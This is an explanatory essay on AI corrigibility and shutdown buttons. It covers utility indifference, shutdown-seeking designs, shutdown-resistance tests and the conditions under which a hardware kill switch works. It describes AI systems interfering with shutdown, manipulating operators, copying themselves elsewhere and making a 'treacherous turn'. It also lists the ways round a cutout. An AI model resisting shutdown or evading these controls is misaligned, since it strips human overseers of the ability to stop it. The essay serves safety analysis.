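Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They set five requirements for a system with a shutdown button: it should shut down when somebody presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause the press, make sure any system it builds also obeys the button, and do its normal job if nobody presses the button. They used the button as a simple model of the wider problem and didn't expect engineers to build their design into real machines.

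One solution is to reward the system for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose a robot expects to earn 10 by finishing its job. If shutting down earns 2, the robot gains 8 by preventing people from pressing the switch. If shutting down earns 15, it gains 5 by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the amount the robot expects to earn from its job changes. A method called utility indifference therefore keeps adjusting the reward to match what the robot would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the switch.

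Soares and colleagues found two faults in this method. One is that the robot will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep the button working on anything it builds. For example, if it writes software for a crane and could save a second by leaving out the stop command, it will leave the command out.

The other fault makes the robot act as though it could avoid bad luck by pressing its own button. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The method values each action by what happens when the button stays unpressed. If the robot builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the value rises to 10. The robot therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

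Later work has repaired parts of the scheme. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can work if, among other conditions, a person is vigilant and can still shut down everything the system has built. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to meet four of the five requirements, whatever the system's goal, and adds an extension for any systems it builds.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped its makers' control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. The system might manipulate people into switching it off, but the paper treats this as a less serious problem. It could still be serious with a walking robot, which might kick someone to get them to press the button.

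Thorstad examines a newer method, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, which trains a system to have no preference between a short run and a long one but to do well in whatever time it has. The training worked almost perfectly in small simulated grids where the system collects coins. Thorstad objects that the method lowers performance. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, a system that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary system would always choose the long run. That loss would be serious in a commercial product but acceptable at a first start, when nobody needs the system to earn anything.

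None of these methods settles whom the system should obey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions, including malicious ones. It calls combining obedience to legitimate authority with ethical limits an unsolved problem. The question of whom to obey matters little for a stop button in a test room, because anyone present should be able to stop the robot.

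### The dispute over shutdown tests

Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, as *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes. Thorstad accepts this but doubts that it is strong evidence about dangerous situations. No serious harm was at stake in the most comprehensive study he found, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from a single model. In three leading models that another team examined, further clarification eliminated the resistance. On this reading, some of the models may have misunderstood what people wanted.

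This explanation is less reassuring for a kill switch, because a system that carries on through a misunderstanding is as dangerous in an emergency as one that carries on to protect its goal. Someone who sees a robot walking towards a colleague has no time to word a request carefully or explain the reason for it. Tests in which a model doesn't resist can also mislead. *ShutdownMod* warns that fixed test scenarios can leak into training data, and a model may then behave well only in situations it has seen before. The tests are a good reason not to rely on a model's cooperation, but they don't show how often a model would resist in real use.

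### When a hardware cutout is decisive

A contactor opens when its coil loses current, whatever the AI core's goal is, so a hardware cutout prevents the system from resisting by disabling the shutdown code. That is only one of the four kinds of resistance that Soares and colleagues list. The system might still block the button, manipulate the person who would press it, or continue on other machines. The cutout therefore makes the system's goal irrelevant only if the system can do none of these three things.

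| Condition | First start on a bench | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| The AI core has no control over the circuit | Met, if the engineers have tested every line | Often lost when software manages the power, or when a robot can reach the button |
| No copy is running elsewhere or can start by itself | Met, if the core has an air gap and any other copy is switched off | Lost when several sites run the model |
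| A person notices the danger in time | Partly met | Often lost, because nobody watches most of the work |
| That person is willing to press | Usually met, because a stop costs a few minutes | Weaker, because a stop affects customers and revenue |

On the bench, the walking robot's core can't energise its own enable line, and the robot can't walk to the button. The development computer may hold a second copy of the model for comparing commands, so the engineers should switch that computer off too when they use the kill switch.

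Noticing a fault in time is the hardest of these conditions to meet, even on a bench. A full-speed kick is too fast for anybody to stop, while other faults are too slow or too well hidden to notice, such as a model gradually filling a disk with data it shouldn't keep. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites an argument that early detection is essential to corrigibility, because otherwise the harm may be done before anyone uses the means of correction. Engineers can avoid relying on detection for a particular line by leaving it disconnected.

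The conditions also depend on one another. If a model can copy itself to another computer in two minutes and the person needs ten to notice, the cutout will stop only the original. If the model can talk to the person holding the switch, it can affect what they notice and whether they press it. Engineers can unplug a robot's speaker for the first tests. For a language model, they can give the switch to somebody who watches the network traffic and doesn't read the model's messages.

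A deployed system can lose these conditions one at a time through ordinary decisions. A company adds a second site for reliability, lets the model manage the servers to save labour, and moves the person who watched it to another job. It also becomes less clear what "off" means. Soares and colleagues note that it is simple to suspend a program that runs on a single computer and has barely interacted with the outside world. If the system is running a building site, cutting its power could leave heavy machinery in a dangerous position.

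Good behaviour on the bench is also weak evidence about a capable system, because resistance can't succeed there. Soares and colleagues describe how a system might behave as its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Such a system would have the same clean test record as one that would never resist being switched off. Engineers should therefore check each condition again before they open a network link or let the robot off its frame, regardless of its test record.
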